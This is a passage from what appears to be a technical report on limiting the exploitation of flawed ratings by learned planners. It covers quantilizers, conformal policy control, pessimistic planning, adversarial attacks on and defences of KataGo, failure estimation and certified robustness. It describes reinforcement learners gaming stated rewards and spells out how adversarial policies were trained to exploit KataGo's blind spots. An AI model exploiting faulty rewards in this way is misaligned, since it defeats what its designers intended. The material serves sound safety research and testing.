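$$Q(a)\le \frac{P(a)}{q}\ \text{ for every action } a,$$

$$\text{so}\quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

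The first line holds because the quantilizer multiplies the reference probabilities within the top fraction by $1/q$. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, choosing from the top 10% has an average cost "no more than 10 times" that of the reference. For the top 1%, the factor is 100.

A planner could do this with the candidates it already draws. On the Wall task, it would draw 9,000 action sequences once from the starting distribution, rate them all, and execute one of the best 90 at random. That gives $r = 100$, whereas picking the single best of the 9,000 gives a weaker bound, with $r = 9{,}000$. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends taking the best of $N$ samples, which it describes as simpler and almost as good. For $r = 100$, the best of 100 samples outranks 99.0% of reference plans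 on average, compared with 99.5% for a plan drawn from the top 1%.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest average rating of any strategy that makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference. It makes the top-rated actions as likely as this limit allows and never takes the others. Any strategy that exceeds the limit for some action has a worse guarantee, because the whole hidden loss might lie on that action. *When to use quantilization* applies this to agents that maximise the rating minus a penalty for improbable actions. These agents still tend to settle on one action, so in a continuous space their possible loss is unbounded.

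The first objection is that the reference must itself be safe. If 1% of human demonstrations end in an accident, the bound for $q = 0.01$ is 100%. A subtler problem is that the reference may have an acceptable average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer can keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best guarantee in this case. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. If hidden harm has a known maximum but hidden benefit does not, either imitation or full optimisation does better than anything in between. This offsetting problem doesn't arise for a certificate that only counts failures, since a failure count can't be negative.

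A small $q$ also brings back the original problem. If reference actions carry an average hidden loss of $k$, the quantilizer's loss may be as high as $k/q$. Lowering $q$ towards zero helps only if the average rating rises faster than $1/q$, which is impossible when ratings have an upper limit. So either some intermediate $q$ is best or the quantilizer does no better than imitation, and the user has to know roughly how large $k$ is to tell which.

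Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differs from the intended one. In a version of the video game Pinball, for example, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. The quantilizers learned to imitate the best-scoring human recordings, while ordinary reinforcement learning maximised the stated reward. On all three tasks, reinforcement learning exploited the stated reward and did badly on the intended one, where the quantilizers beat it. The quantilizers beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, and the advantage was clear only at $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including Pinball, the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee. Networks trained on a few hundred or thousand recordings only approximate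 a quantilizer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

These tests concern faulty rewards, but quantilization applies equally well to a faulty world model. Carey notes that Nikhil Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at it in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model.

### When decisions repeat

The ratios for successive decisions multiply. Suppose a warehouse robot twice chooses where to leave a pallet, and for each choice, the reference blocks an exit 1% of the time. The reference then blocks both exits once in 10,000 runs. A planner with $r = 10$ for each decision may block each exit 10% of the time and both 1% of the time, a hundredfold increase. A planner that searches five times, with $r = 100$ each time, has a combined ratio of up to $10^{10}$. To keep the combined ratio at 100, each search would need a ratio of at most about 2.5.

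Treating a whole plan as one action avoids the problem, but the planner can then no longer replan. The alternative is to assume that harm doesn't depend on particular combinations of actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes this assumption for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It replaces the unknown penalty on a whole history with an unknown penalty in each step's reward. Under that assumption, an algorithm can compute the best cautious policy in polynomial time, so the task is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption would not hold for the pallets unless the state description recorded which exits were already blocked.

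### Conformal policy control

The user of a quantilizer sets $q$ without knowing what failure rate will result. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), the user instead sets the failure rate they will tolerate, $\alpha$, and the algorithm determines how far the new policy may depart from an old one. Conformal methods use a calibration sample to give guarantees without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

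The algorithm needs a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose true average loss is at most $\alpha$, and an optimised policy $\pi_t$, which may come from any training method. The loss can be any bounded number, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The basic version has five steps:

1. Run the safe policy, record the loss of each action, and set some of the records aside for calibration.
2. Use the rest to train the optimised policy.
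3. For a small limit $\beta$, define a clipped policy by capping the optimised policy's probabilities at $\beta$ times the safe policy's and rescaling them to add up to one: $\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$.
4. Estimate the clipped policy's risk by giving each calibration record the weight $\pi^{(\beta)}/\pi_0$ and averaging the losses. Include an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. Raise $\beta$ until the estimate exceeds $\alpha$, and keep the last value that passed.
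5. Draw actions from the optimised policy and accept each with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$, drawing again after a rejection. The accepted actions follow the clipped policy exactly, and nobody has to compute the rescaling factor.

For example, suppose the safe policy takes a cautious route 90% of the time, a middling one 9.9% and a shortcut 0.1%, while the optimised policy takes them 1%, 9% and 90% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, clipping cuts the shortcut to 1% before rescaling and about 9% afterwards. If the shortcut always fails and the other routes never do, this lowers the failure rate from 90% to about 9%. The shortcut is still about 91 times as likely as under the safe policy, because the $r$ in the basic inequality is $\beta$ divided by the total before rescaling, not $\beta$ itself.

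A simpler procedure, which estimates the risk of every clipped policy and deploys the least cautious one that looks safe, would often choose a policy whose risk was underestimated. The planner makes the same kind of mistake when it chooses an action it has overrated. Prinster and colleagues reduce this danger by testing policies from most to least cautious and stopping at the first that exceeds the risk limit, so every policy more cautious than the chosen one has also passed.

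The imaginary record prevents the algorithm from going far beyond its data. If all $n$ calibration records are successes and their weights average one, the estimated risk is $r/(n+r)$. With 1,000 records and a tolerance of 5%, the search has to stop at $r \approx 53$. A tolerance of one in 10,000 with $r = 100$ would require about a million records, all successes. Conformal policy control therefore needs no fewer records than the basic inequality when the tolerance is strict.

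### Feedback covariate shift and the theorem

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the world's response to each input stays the same. A planner that learns from its own results causes a special kind, *feedback covariate shift*, in which the new mix depends on the data already collected. After the first round, the calibration records are no longer independent, because they come from policies chosen using earlier records. Prinster and colleagues use the fact that the agent causes this shift itself, so the probability that each of its policies would take a given action is known, even though the world's response to that action is not.

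The exact weights in this case add up the probabilities of all the orders in which the records could have arisen. Under these weights, and if any action that is possible under one policy is possible under all, the average loss satisfies

$$\mathbb E[L]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The stability term $\varepsilon$ is the average relative difference between the limits $\beta$ that the algorithm would choose with one record or another left out. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the guarantee is 6.9%, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 14.5%. So if single records can move the chosen limit much, the real guarantee is considerably weaker than the tolerance the user asked for.

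Computing exact weights is also impractical, since even 20 records have more than $10^{18}$ possible orders. The software instead treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations, and a sample can easily miss the rare action with the largest weight.

In the experiment closest to a planner's search, a small language model proposed improved sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial stand-in for molecule design. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols are forbidden and make a sequence infeasible. Without control, training on the scores soon pushed the share of infeasible proposals above 80%. With control, the share stayed close to the chosen tolerance, and tolerances somewhat above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Such loose tolerances make sense when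 a failure wastes only one trial, but the experiment offers little evidence about the much lower failure rates a vehicle would need.

Two further tests used stricter tolerances. In one, a program chose which data to learn from in three datasets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. Conformal control held violations of an artificial constraint to the 20% target, and in some cases the predictions were more accurate than without it. In the other, a standard constrained optimisation method exceeded a 40% violation target at all three settings tried, but stayed well below it under conformal control.

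### Average risk and high-probability risk

The guarantee is an average over situations. A policy with a 5% failure rate may fail every time in one situation in 20 and never in the others, which is realistic if failures cluster. The guarantee also requires the mix of situations to stay the same. If the mix changes, the user has to recalibrate or accept a weaker guarantee.

The likelihoods $\pi_t(a \mid x)$ and $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ must be computable too. A network that gives a probability for each move, like MuZero's policy network, meets this condition. The plan that CEM returns depends on thousands of random draws, and no simple formula gives its probability. An engineer could instead execute a sample from the run's final distribution, which has a known density. But the ratios would be as extreme as in the example with 50 coordinates, and a cap strict enough to control them would remove most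 of the search's influence.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a policy whose risk is well above the tolerance. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that aims to keep the probability that the deployed policy's risk exceeds $\alpha$ below a chosen $\delta$. The user supplies a finite list of candidate policies and a safe fallback. The method estimates each candidate's risk, then estimates a single margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate on the list with probability $1-\delta$. Any candidate whose estimated risk plus the margin is at most $\alpha$ may be deployed. If none qualifies, the method uses the fallback.

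To find the margin, the method multiplies each record's contribution to the estimation error by a random number drawn from a bell curve, takes the largest total error among the candidates, and repeats this many times. It also replaces the exact weights, which are impractical, by taking a table of how likely each past policy was to take each recorded action and alternately rescaling the rows and columns until each row and each column adds up to one.

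The stronger guarantee is asymptotic. The probability of exceeding the tolerance falls to $\delta$ or below in the limit of many rounds, but isn't guaranteed to do so in any particular round. Guo and colleagues tested the method on diagnosing breast cancer, picking stocks and answering safety questions, with tolerances of 4% to 10%. It had the lowest risk of the methods compared on all three tasks and met its targets. The answering task used a fixed series of models, so it didn't involve feedback. None of these tests comes near a failure rate of one in 10,000, where most calibration sets would contain hardly any failures and a bell-curve approximation is least reliable.

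### Pessimistic planning

A different approach leaves the search unrestricted and lowers the ratings that might be wrong. Two methods from 2020 established this approach for planners that learn from fixed recordings. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts from each step's predicted reward a multiple of the model's estimated error at that step. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, and ends the episode with a heavy penalty when the planner reaches an unknown pair.

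The reasoning behind both is easiest to see for whole plans. Let $\hat V(a)$ be a plan's rating, $V(a)$ its true value and $u(a)$ an estimate of the rating's error. If the true error never exceeds $u(a)$, and the planner picks the plan $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat V - u$, then for every other plan $a$

$$V(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat a)-u(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat V(a)-u(a)\;\ge\;V(a)-2u(a)$$

The chosen plan is at least as good as its lowered rating, and it falls short of any alternative by at most twice the error estimate for that alternative. For example, if one plan is rated 0.95 with a possible error of 0.4 and another is rated 0.80 with a possible error of 0.05, the planner picks the second, whose true value is at least 0.75. These guarantees don't depend on the number of candidates, so they hold for 9,000 as well as for 100. They also don't require any ratio to stay small or failures to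 be rare under any reference.

All of this requires $u$ to be valid for every plan the search considers. An estimate that holds for all but one plan in 10,000 is not good enough, because the search now looks for plans with high $\hat V - u$, and plans whose error exceeds $u$ are the most likely to score high. The lowered rating then has the same selection problem as the original.

In practice, MOPO and MOReL get their estimates from several networks trained on the same recordings. MOPO uses the largest uncertainty from any network, and MOReL uses how far the networks' predictions disagree. Both are good signals of unfamiliar situations, but networks that learn the same mistake agree. On the Wall task, every network trained on the mislabelled positions would have learned the same wrong movement, and their agreement would have made the flawed plans look reliable.

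More recent work on language models applies pessimism to the choice among sampled answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduces an algorithm that penalises chi-squared divergence from the reference model and uses rejection sampling to choose an answer under that penalty, without retraining. The penalty replaces the error estimate, because the reward model is assumed to be least reliable for answers the reference model rarely gives. By the comparison above, the penalty protects against rare failures better than a KL penalty but less well than a cap on every ratio.

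*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a simpler rule with the same purpose. Ordinary best-of-$N$ can still exploit the reward model's errors even when $N$ is well tuned. With the new rule, more samples never make the result worse, and the two methods otherwise perform similarly. The user still has to tune the new rule's own setting, which controls how far answers may depart from the reference. According to the paper, ordinary best-of-$N$ is therefore likely to remain the dominant method where a decline with more samples is not a concern.

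## What does it show when attackers search for failures?

Capping a policy or lowering uncertain ratings requires some knowledge of where the ratings are wrong, and records of ordinary behaviour may contain none of the failures that matter. Testers can instead search for failures deliberately. The best-documented case is in the game of Go, because researchers have attacked the same program both before and after its defences improved.

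The program is KataGo, which learned by playing against itself. Like Leela, it searches with the actual rules of the game and learns only its policy and value function. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of simulations per move. A recent KataGo network is superhuman with about 64 visits or more.

### How an adversary learns to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained networks to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The training works as follows:

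1. An adversary with random weights plays games against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. To choose a move, the adversary searches a tree of possible futures. It uses its own network for its own moves and samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network.
3. The adversary trains only on its own turns, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to versions that search more.

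The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbids such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. That result puts this adversary's win rate at no more than 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program, the new adversary won all 1,048 games against the program playing without search.

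The new adversary used the *cyclic attack*. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo's moves in these games are therefore flawed plans.

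The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the undefended KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search makes KataGo lose less often, but no practical amount removes the vulnerability.

The adversary is a poor player in general, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

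Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. So a failure can be rare enough in ordinary use to go unnoticed for years and still let an attacker succeed 97% of the time.

### What the network's activations show

To find out why KataGo misjudges the ring, Wang and colleagues compared its internal activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, which breaks the ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A later version of KataGo, trained on examples of the attack, differed from the original in a similar pattern at the same channels.

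This suggests that these channels are involved in judging cyclic groups and that the extra training changed them. It doesn't establish that they cause the mistake, because comparing activations can't separate causes from side effects.

In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, KataGo's developer suggests a reason for the mistake. A group usually survives if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. As a rule of thumb, players treat an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule works for ordinary groups but not for groups that loop back on themselves. Such loops are very rare in self-play, so the network applies to them what it learned from ordinary groups.

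### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a version trained further won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much training on such positions.

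Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary to beat the updated KataGo. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. A ring of stones can span much of the board, which made this design a plausible cause of the failure. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in which any point can influence any other within one layer. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

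The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each defended network. The compute column shows the attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's, and a dash means there is no figure for that amount of search.

| Defence | Attack | Compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
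| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

Wang and colleagues put the original attacker's training compute at 14% of KataGo's instead of 10%, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's compute. Tseng and colleagues also quote win rates of 92% and 90% against the first two defences, but don't state how much search was used.

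The compute column includes the computing inherited from earlier attackers, so it hides how little more some of the repeat attacks needed. The cyclic attacker of May 2024 began as the attacker of May 2023 and needed about 290 further days of computing on one graphics processor. That is 0.7% of the computing used to train the network it beat, whose developers had by then added examples from the two most recent attacks. Most of the 467% for the transformer comes from training the original adversary. The extra training took about 73% of the computing used to train the transformer, which was itself a modest amount.

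The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They consider self-play training a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore such positions.

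The *gift attack* exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The error is only two or three moves deep, so a larger search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of a ring.

The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both networks using 4,096 visits, the undefended network that Tseng and colleagues started from won 66% of games against the final defended one.

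### Has anything changed since?

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had some success with a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the original cyclic adversary, their measure of the attack's success was 70% for a purely convolutional network and 24% for the hybrid. However, the games were fixed in advance, and earlier defences had already achieved resistance to a fixed attack. The harder test is to train a new adversary against the hybrid network.

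KataGo has since moved to transformers, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells game analysis. The new networks are stronger, but neither strength nor a transformer architecture protected earlier programs from attackers.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because its training contains many more examples of them. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because loops can differ in size, in the number of empty points beside each group and in how several groups interact. The network will still misjudge some combinations.

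### A cluster that repairs do not exhaust

Nearly all the effective attacks on the defended programs were cyclic. This is evidence that KataGo's failures cluster, but it is weaker than the count suggests because most of the new adversaries began as copies of older cyclic ones, and once an attack works, further training is unlikely to replace it with a different kind. The best evidence comes from two adversaries that started from the same early version, which did not yet use the cyclic attack. One, trained against the program that the nine rounds produced, still found a cyclic attack, while the other found the gift attack. So the cyclic weakness is easy to find without starting from a cyclic adversary, but there is at least one other weakness.

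The defended networks learned to beat the cyclic attacks they had seen but lost to new variants. If all cyclic failures had one cause inside the network, repairing that cause would have removed them together. Tseng and colleagues observe that the variants look almost alike to people, who can defend against all of them with the same simple idea, but that what the network learns from one variant does not transfer to the next. For repair, the failures are therefore many separate problems, even though people would describe them as one.

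Repairing the failures that attackers find may leave most of a weakness in place. Suppose a weakness has 10,000 variants, and each repair removes the variant just found along with 5% of those that remain. After nine rounds, about 63% of the variants are left. But the program now beats every attack it has met, so a tester who reused those attacks would conclude that the weakness was gone.

An engineer can apply the same loop to a planner that has no opponent. The planner's own search serves as the adversary by proposing plans. The engineer executes them, adds those that fail to the training data, retrains the world model and searches again. The Go results imply that the engineer should judge the retrained planner by a fresh search on the new model, not by replaying the old flawed plans. They also suggest that better coverage of the cluster matters more than another round against a single attack.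 *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method for this, MADRID, which uses a quality-diversity search to collect many different settings in which an agent does badly instead of training one opponent to exploit a single weakness.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

Failed attacks on the nine-round defence could also have given false comfort. The adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained separately won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where further training brought no improvement. Another separately trained adversary won 91% at 512 visits and also failed against deeper searches. From these two results alone, someone could have concluded that the defended network was safe at 4,096 visits, but the adversary from the final round won 59% of its games there.

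Tseng and colleagues make such claims more exact by defining the *training-compute robustness* of a program. This is the least computation needed to train an adversary that achieves a given win rate against it, when the adversary may use no more search per move than the program does. For a win rate of 50%, the robustness can't exceed the computation needed to train the program, because a copy would win half the games.

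A successful attack sets an upper limit on the least compute an attacker needs to find a failure, but a failed attack sets no lower limit, because another starting point or training method might succeed with less. So "no attacker succeeded within this compute" describes only the attackers who tried. It is stronger evidence when the attackers are more numerous and varied and have more access to the system and larger budgets. A useful report states all of these, along with how much search the defender used. It should also state whether the same attackers succeed against comparable systems with known weaknesses, since an attack that never finds anything is uninformative.

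*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents for small poker games and a learned adversary that takes away some of their available actions. The adversary had 2.2 times the effect of removing actions at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in a version with 5,531 states. If that trend extends to other settings, random disturbances become a weaker substitute for an attack as the system grows.

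For a planner without an opponent, a failed attack can be more reassuring than it is in Go. The tester can search the same plans with a larger budget than the planner has, and can select for plans that fail when executed, while the planner selects only for a good rating. If the tester's stronger search finds no well-rated plan that fails, the planner's weaker search is less likely to find one. This argument does not give a statistical bound on the exploitation rate.

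### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Random tests allow a more definite statement about unseen failures. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort the results of $n$ independent tests into kinds, with success as one of them, and let $f_1$ be the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new kind is

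$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose an engineer executes 10,000 randomly drawn plans for a warehouse robot, and 60 fail. A wet patch on the floor caused 41 of the failures, a narrow door caused 15, and a low shelf caused two. The other two failures had two different causes, each seen only once, so the chance that the next plan fails in a new way is about 2/10,000, or 0.02%. If the engineer could fix all five known causes without creating new ones, the failure rate would fall from about 0.6% to about 0.02%.

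The reason the estimate works is short. Let kind $i$ have probability $p_i$. It occurs exactly once in $n$ tests with probability $n p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so on average

$$\frac{\mathbb E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the chance that one test shows kind $i$ and $n-1$ other tests do not. The sum is therefore exactly the chance that the next test after $n-1$ tests shows a new kind, which is almost the same as the chance after $n$. The formula holds however many kinds exist and however common each one is.

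The result is an estimate, not an upper bound. If no kind of failure occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though unseen kinds may remain. To get a bound, the engineer can freeze the list of known kinds and run a new batch of random tests. If 10,000 tests reveal no new kind, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of finding one is at most 0.03% per test.

How much remains to be found also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. Hardly anything new remains if all cyclic attacks on KataGo are one kind, but almost every find is new if each variant counts separately. An engineer who wants to know which failures will be left after repairs has to group them so that repairing one repairs the others in its group. The Go experiments show that this may not work with groups that seem obvious to people.

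### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The derivation assumes that every test is drawn from the same distribution, independently of earlier results. An attacker deliberately violates this assumption by trying more of whatever has worked. The cyclic adversary won 1,048 games in a row. If all those wins count as one kind of failure, no kind occurred exactly once, so the estimate for new kinds is zero. The estimate is zero because the adversary repeats itself, and it doesn't indicate how many other weaknesses KataGo has.

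Software engineers meet the same problem in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and alter it to produce more inputs. In 2021 Marcel Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed that estimators made for random testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in such a campaign. As the fuzzer collects better starting inputs, its chance of finding a particular bug rises, so early results underestimate what later tests will find. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough may have needed to run the fuzzer many times as long.

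Their remedy is to estimate the chance that the next input reaches new code, and to correct that estimate for how the fuzzer changes over time. The estimate serves as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug, because a bug that the campaign has not found will usually involve code that it has not reached. Inputs that reach new code are common enough to count even when there are no crashes.

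This does not apply directly to a learned planner, because a neural network does much the same arithmetic on every input and a tester soon runs out of new code to reach. The tester would need another measure of novelty, such as the type of board position or the sequence of rooms a robot passes through. The limit would then hold only if new failures were also novel by that measure. A measure based on single actions would miss the flawed plans on the Cube task, which consisted mostly of ordinary actions.

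In earlier work, from 2020, Böhme and Brandon Falk found that discovering the same bugs twice as fast takes about twice as many machines, but that the number of machines must be multiplied for each fixed number of additional bugs found in the same time. If attacks on planners behave similarly, going from a thousand to two thousand hours of search without finding a new failure adds about as much assurance as going from one hour to two. It therefore makes sense to report attack budgets on a logarithmic scale.

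### Tests that need no right answer

All these methods require a way to recognise a failure. Testers can use a tablebase for chess endgames and a simulator for the Wall task. For most Go positions nobody knows the right evaluation, but a tester can still check whether two evaluations are compatible.

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested whether Leela Chess Zero rates equivalent positions alike. A chess position and its mirror image have the same value if neither side can still castle, so an accurate program should give them the same rating. The researchers found pairs of equivalent boards to which Leela gave opposing evaluations. If two ratings that should be equal differ by $d$, their errors add up to at least $d$, so at least one of them is wrong by $d/2$ or more. A tester can thus prove that an error exists, and its minimum size, without knowing which rating is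 right.

Consistent ratings can still be wrong, so passing a consistency check does not show that a program is correct. A Go board has eight equivalent orientations, and KataGo by default averages its policy over them. Averaging removes disagreement between orientations, but if the network misjudges a ring of stones in all eight, the average is just as wrong, and comparing orientations does not reveal the error.

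A different check follows the ratings over a game. If a program's probabilities are right on average for the games it is playing, its estimated chance of losing, $L_t$, should not drift in a predictable direction. Probability theory then limits how often a confident rating can reverse:

$$P\big(L_t \text{ ever reaches } b\big) \le \frac{L_0}{b}$$

In games where a program estimates its chance of losing at 1%, that estimate should later rise to 50% at most 2% of the time. Against the cyclic adversary, KataGo's confidence in winning typically fell from above 99% to near zero, far more often than this limit allows. The check reveals this only in games that contain a ring, so KataGo could easily pass it in self-play, where rings are very rare. A consistency check can replace the judge who decides whether the program failed, but the tester still has to find an input that makes it fail.

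Some checks require two evaluations to differ rather than agree. In gift-attack positions, the winner depends on the exact rule about repeated positions, so changing that rule should change KataGo's evaluation. But the network's predictions stay the same, which reveals the blind spot without anyone playing out the game.

The rules of a game can also determine what counts as a failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks that learned a board game by predicting sequences of moves. An attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the network continue with an illegal one. One version of the attacker picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to illegal replies. Another uses a probe that reads the board position from the network's activations, and picks the move that makes the probe's reading least accurate. A simple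 program can recognise an illegal reply, which proves that the network has failed to track the game correctly.

When a planner that acts in the world fails, it is often hard to tell whether it made a bad decision or faced a hopeless situation. Warner and colleagues had to judge this for the truck's collisions, four of which they considered unavoidable. In 2022, Jörg Hoffmann, Maria Christakis and colleagues proposed a way to settle some of these cases automatically for learned policies in simulated games. They compare a situation with a *relaxation*, a version that is at least as easy. If the policy succeeds in the original situation but fails in the relaxation, the failure was avoidable, because what worked in the original would also have worked in the relaxation.

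Suppose a robot delivers a parcel in 12 steps while one aisle is blocked. When the aisle is open, the robot takes 20 steps. The 12-step route is still available, so the robot has wasted at least 8 steps, and the tester knows this without computing the best route. If chance affects the outcome, the tester has to repeat both runs to check that the difference isn't luck.

The first relaxations were designed by hand for each game. In 2023 Jan Eisenhut, Álvaro Torralba, Christakis and Hoffmann showed how to derive such comparisons automatically for classical planning problems, in which the effects of actions are certain and the task has a formal description. A learned world model that predicts images has no such description, so an engineer would again have to decide by hand which situations are easier. A policy that fails in both versions of a task also passes the test, because the comparison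 gives no evidence that either version could have been solved.

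## What can be proved about a policy whose inputs are perturbed?

A proof can cover a whole set of inputs, including those that no test or attack has tried. Most proofs about learned policies assume an adversary who can alter the policy's observations by at most a fixed amount. The simplest show that no such alteration can change the policy's next action.

### Passing bounds through a network

The networks in these proofs consist mainly of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a policy takes the action with the higher of two ratings, and the preferred action's rating exceeds the other by

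$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The policy observes $x=0$, where the gap is 1, but an adversary can move $x$ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. If the gap stays above zero over that whole range, the action cannot change.

Interval bounds treat each ReLU separately. The input $x+1$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first ReLU outputs at least 0.5. The second outputs at most 0.5. The resulting lower bound on the gap is $0.5-0.5=0$, which allows a tie and certifies nothing. This bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest first output, at $x=-0.5$, with the largest second output, at $x=0.5$, and $x$ can't take both values at once.

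A linear relaxation avoids this by keeping $x$ in the formula. The first ReLU always has a positive input, so its output is exactly $x+1$. The second is what Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call undecided, because its input can have either sign. For inputs between $l$ and $u$, an undecided ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

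$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{u}{u-l}(x-l)=0.5x+0.25$$

Subtracting this line from $x+1$ gives $g(x)\ge 0.5x+0.75$, which is at least 0.5 over the whole range. That is also the true minimum, so the relaxation certifies the action.

Linear relaxations don't always give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. Everett and colleagues bound an undecided ReLU from below by a parallel line, here $0.5x$. If the gap were $0.1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, interval bounds would give the true minimum of 0.1, while the line would give −0.15. A tool can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one. In a deep network, each undecided ReLU adds some slack, and looser bounds leave more ReLUs undecided in the next layer. A certificate can therefore fail even when the action cannot change.

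### From bounds to actions

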